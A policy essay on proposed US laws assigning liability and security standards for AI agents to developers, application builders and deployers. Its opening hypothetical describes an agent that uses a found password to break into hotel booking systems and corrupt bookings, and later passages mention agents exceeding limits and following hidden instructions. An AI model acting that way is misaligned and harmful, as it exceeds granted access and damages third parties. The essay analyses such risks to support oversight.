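Suppose two travel agencies buy the same agent to collect hotel prices. The first lets it run any command and visit any website. In May a manager reads in the log that the agent found a password on a public page and used it to enter a hotel's booking system. The prices were useful, so she changes nothing. In June the agent enters another hotel's system and corrupts its bookings, at a cost of $60,000.

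This agency would be in serious legal trouble under the bill because it chose to run the agent, knew that the agent broke into systems, and ignored the risk. Under current law, its lawyers could at least argue that nobody at the agency intended the agent to enter the second hotel's systems.

The second agency allows the agent to visit only 40 approved sites and enforces the limit in its network. Staff review the logs every week, and an alarm cuts off the agent if it tries to log in anywhere. One approved hotel has a faulty web page that opens its booking system without a login. The agent enters the system through that page and corrupts the bookings, and this hotel also loses $60,000. The agency had no warning and had taken sensible precautions, so it was not reckless and the operator standard would not apply. The hotel would have to try a negligence claim, which would also be weak, or bring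 a claim against the developer.

The company that built the agent may count as its developer even though another company trained the model. Hawley wrote of corporations that "design the agents", which describes an application builder at least as well as OpenAI or Anthropic. If the bill has that meaning, it would bind builders of every size, with no training threshold. A builder would also find it hard to deny having reason to know about the danger, because the large model developers publish tests of their models' hacking skills. The dispute would be about safeguards, such as whether the builder should have shipped the agent with a list of approved sites switched on.

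Unlike most other proposals, the bill would also apply to an American who, like the Rotterdam teacher, runs OpenClaw at home. But it concerns only hacking, so it would not cover an agent that sends power through a line someone is repairing or pays 4,000 people by mistake. It also would not require anyone to test an agent or report an incident. The threat of prison may make managers more careful, but perhaps not those who think a break-in is unlikely.

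Congress had not passed the bill by 9 November. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. The White House and much of Hawley's party disagree with his position, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.

#### Wider liability bills

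Other drafts cover more kinds of harm. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March, would make developers liable for harms including physical, financial and psychological harm. A deployer that substantially modified or intentionally misused a product would count as a developer, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). If adding scaffolding counts as a substantial modification, many builders would be liable as developers.

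Blackburn's draft would also make the developer and the deployer jointly liable if both contributed to the harm. If a court awarded a clinic $3 million and the deployer had only $500,000, the clinic could collect the rest from the model's developer. Contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable, which would weaken clauses that make a business customer "solely responsible" for an AI system's mistakes. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 likewise has separate sections on developer and deployer liability and another on unconscionable limits to liability.

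### Standards for keeping track of agents

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September to deal with agents that companies don't know they have. A company can't supervise these agents, which an employee may have installed or a supplier may have added to software the company already uses. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to publish standards for deploying agents securely.

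*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) lists what the standards would cover. An organisation would keep a continuous inventory of the agents on its systems and verify who built and who operates each one, without relying on the vendor's word. It would watch for hidden instructions, data theft and agents exceeding their limits, and it could withdraw an agent's access at any time. The standards would also cover tamper-evident logs, according to *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026).

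NIST would have a year from enactment to write the standards, which would be voluntary for most organisations. Federal agencies and their contractors would be under pressure to follow them. A software company that wanted to sell an agent to a government department would have to take them into account, but the Sacramento property firm could ignore them.

An inventory could let a hospital discover that the network engineer is running OpenClaw on a laptop that holds the hospital's passwords, and cut off the agent's access before anything happened. The inventory would help less with an agent that the hospital knows about but has configured badly, since a listed agent with a verified maker can still delete the wrong records.

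Some of the bill's supporters have a commercial interest in it. Palo Alto Networks sells network security, and Infoblox, which sells products for the internet's domain name system, praised the bill for promoting standards built on that system. Their interest does not make the idea bad, but NIST would have to make sure small companies could follow the standards without buying these companies' products.

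The standards could also matter in court. If Congress passed the Hawley and Murphy bill as well, a deployer that kept an inventory and reliable logs would have good evidence that it was not reckless. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Chris Painter, president of the AI testing organisation METR, said agents work so fast and do so much that people often cannot supervise them in detail. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that companies rely on other AI systems to monitor agents. A court should therefore not expect a careful deployer to read every step, but it could reasonably expect limits that the agent cannot override and somebody who responds to an alarm.

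Sabin reports that Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, from July, would instead direct the Federal Trade Commission to create independent bodies that vet agent vendors and assess their security. The vetting would apply to application builders whether or not they train models, so this is one of the few bills that would examine them before anything goes wrong. Under the bill, NIST would also identify or develop protocols that let a user give an agent limited authority and take it back. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects arguments about liability when an agent misreads an instruction, for example when a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive one than expected.

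### Federal rules for developers and the states' room to act

The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), would require large developers of frontier models to publish risk frameworks and reports. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft sets the threshold for "large" at $500 million in annual revenue and would require those developers to hire licensed outside organisations to check their compliance. These duties would not apply to a company that builds agents on frontier models but has never trained one.

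The draft would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* explains that states could still pass generally applicable laws and regulate models after deployment. The ban would presumably suspend much of SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois.

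If states lost the power to regulate training but kept the power to regulate use, a state legislature worried about AI would have more reason to write rules for builders and deployers. A state could probably still require them to limit an agent's access to a water plant. It is less clear whether it could require them to test a retrained model, because retraining arguably counts as developing a model rather than using it.

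In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill requiring independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as the text of one part of their earlier draft. The draft's bar on state laws was in a separate part, which suggests that the sponsors left it out, but a short clause in the new bill could have the same effect.

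Another bill from July, by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous. The order would go to the developer, but it would also stop every customer's agent running on the developer's servers. A utility that depended on such an agent would need a plan for losing it without notice.

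| Proposal, 2026 | Stage | Who would have the main duties | Effect on builders and deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced 1 October | Operators and developers of agents | Liability for hacking, without a size or training threshold |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Introduced 9 September | NIST, federal agencies and contractors | Standards for tracking agents; voluntary for most |
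| AI AGENT Act | Introduced in July | Federal Trade Commission and agent vendors | Independent vetting of vendors |
| Trump America AI Act | Draft, March | Developers and deployers | A developer's liability for deployers that substantially modify or misuse a product |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, June | Large frontier developers | No direct duties; states could still regulate use |
| Obernolte and Trahan's narrower bill | Introduced in July | Large frontier developers | No direct duties |

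### The case for leaving builders out

One good reason to focus on developers is that there are few of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that five to ten American companies produce frontier systems. A small government office can read ten risk frameworks closely and question the people who wrote them, but it could not do this for thousands of builders, many of them abroad and some working alone from home.

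The cost would also be poorly distributed. If, for illustration, 20,000 builders each had to spend $50,000 a year on a framework and safety tests, the total would be $1 billion, and most of it would go on agents that book meeting rooms or summarise invoices. A fixed cost is a heavier burden on a small firm. A company with 5,000 employees could easily absorb $50,000, but a company with three might give up its product, leaving its customers with fewer suppliers to choose from.

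Safeguards in the model also apply to every product built on it. If a developer trains its model to refuse to hack into hospitals and watches for customers who try to make it do so, thousands of builders benefit without doing anything. This is more efficient than asking each builder to invent its own protection.

A builder's scaffolding can make a model more capable than it was in the developer's tests. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, addresses much of this problem. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to test models with techniques that bring out their full abilities, such as better scaffolding, more tools and more computing time. The tests must match both what realistic attackers could achieve and the setting in which the developer expects people to use the model, including equivalent scaffolding and access to tools.

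A developer cannot satisfy the Code by testing a bare model in a chat window. If a better harness raised a model's hacking ability as much as it raised GPT-6 Astra's score on puzzle games, a proper test under the Code should reveal the increase before release. The safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that has not signed must show in another way that it meets the AI Act's requirements.

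Sharing duties among more companies is also risky, because each may assume another has done the work. Anthropic and Irregular both relied on a mistaken belief about the internet connection in their tests. A law that made developers, builders and deployers all responsible for "safety" could cause the same confusion on a larger scale.

### What a developer cannot foresee

The Code works best for capability, a property of the model and its scaffolding that a developer can test in a laboratory. A developer can also foresee that some customers will give their agents too much access, but it cannot know which ones, or that a travel agency's agent has found a password to a hotel's bookings.

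A developer also cannot test a model with software that does not exist yet. It may test a model in February and release it in March, and a specialist company may write a harness for controlling chemical plants in September. Before release, the developer can only test the model with plausible industrial tools. The Code asks developers to monitor models after release and to tell builders and users how to report serious incidents. But it binds only the developer, so a builder that discovers a dangerous behaviour may keep it to itself.

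Nor do safeguards always travel with the model, because a builder that fine-tunes an open-weight model may weaken them.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the principle, now common in the economics of law, that responsibility should fall on whoever can avoid an accident at the lowest cost. For an unknown ability in a model, that is usually the developer. For an unsafe default setting, it is the builder, because one change protects all its customers. For a password that the agent does not need, it is the deployer, who can remove it in what may be five minutes. This division also makes confusion about responsibility less likely, because each company has a particular job.

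The arguments about numbers and cost are strong against requiring every builder to write a framework, but much weaker against duties that depend on what the agent does. A duty to report serious harm costs a company almost nothing if its agent causes none. If one in 1,000 of the 20,000 hypothetical builders had a reportable incident each year, the government would receive 20 reports a year, which a small office could read. Similarly, a rule for agents that control dangerous equipment would not apply to the meeting-room agent.

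A builder may be reluctant to report harm for fear that the report will help a victim sue. American aviation regulators address a similar fear by waiving some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. A law on agents could give reports similar limited protection without shielding the company from liability for the harm itself.

### Regulating the large company instead of the model

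Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a frontier AI statute should cover large companies based on the characteristics of the companies themselves, with less weight on how a particular model was trained or used. They call this entity-based regulation. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, partly because their risky products change faster than legislators can list them.

They object that use-based rules, such as the EU AI Act and a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, burden everyone who uses AI. They argue that higher compliance costs discourage customers from adopting the technology, which in turn burdens developers. They also doubt that such rules address the most distinctive dangers of frontier AI, such as systems that deceive their users or carry out large cyberattacks. The EU's high-risk category supports this doubt, because it covers an agent that ranks job applicants but not one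 that breaks into networks.

They are at least as critical of rules that depend on training computation. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which became more accurate when it had more time to think about a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the proposed threshold of 10^26 operations but beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, so training computation had become a poorer guide to what a model could do.

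The amount of computation used in training is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computation used to generate artificial training data, or a failed training run that the company restarted from an earlier point. States might give different answers, so the same model could be covered in one state but not in another. Companies would also have a reason to design their training to stay just below the threshold.

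One proposal is that a company's total yearly spending on AI research and development, or on computing power, could trigger the duties. The duties would then cover the company's activities as a whole, including how it protects secret training methods and guards against sabotage by its own staff.

SB 53 treats Cursor's coding agent differently depending on whether it runs on Grok or Claude. A law that covered SpaceX as a company could end that difference by requiring SpaceX to manage the risk from the agent whichever model a programmer chose.

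It is less clear whether Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would cover a large builder that trains no models. They aim it at companies "developing the most powerful AI models and systems", and they point out that a system's abilities increasingly come from its scaffolding and the computing power used to run it. By that reasoning, the law should cover a company that builds one of the most capable agents in the world, even if it rents every model. But they usually write of "large AI developers", and their examples are companies that train models, so they may not have had such a builder in mind.

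The wording of the spending test would probably decide whether a builder is covered. A builder might pay model suppliers $900 million a year and spend another $200 million designing and testing its agents. If the threshold were $500 million in research and development spending, the builder would fall well short, because its payments to suppliers are mostly the cost of running its service. If the test also counted rented computing power, the builder would be covered, but so might a large bank that uses agents to answer customers and develops nothing at the frontier.

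Congress could avoid that by counting only spending on developing general-purpose agents and setting a lower threshold than for companies that train models. Copying SB 53 without its training test would not work, because the remaining test of $500 million in revenue would cover supermarket chains. A narrower test seems justified for the few builders whose scaffolding makes a model much more capable, since their agents may differ most from what the model's developer tested.

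Such a law would still leave out small companies, including some with very dangerous access. A contractor with six employees may maintain the control systems of 30 water utilities and let an agent do the work overnight. It might spend $20,000 a year on AI, but that amount doesn't measure how many pumps the agent could stop.
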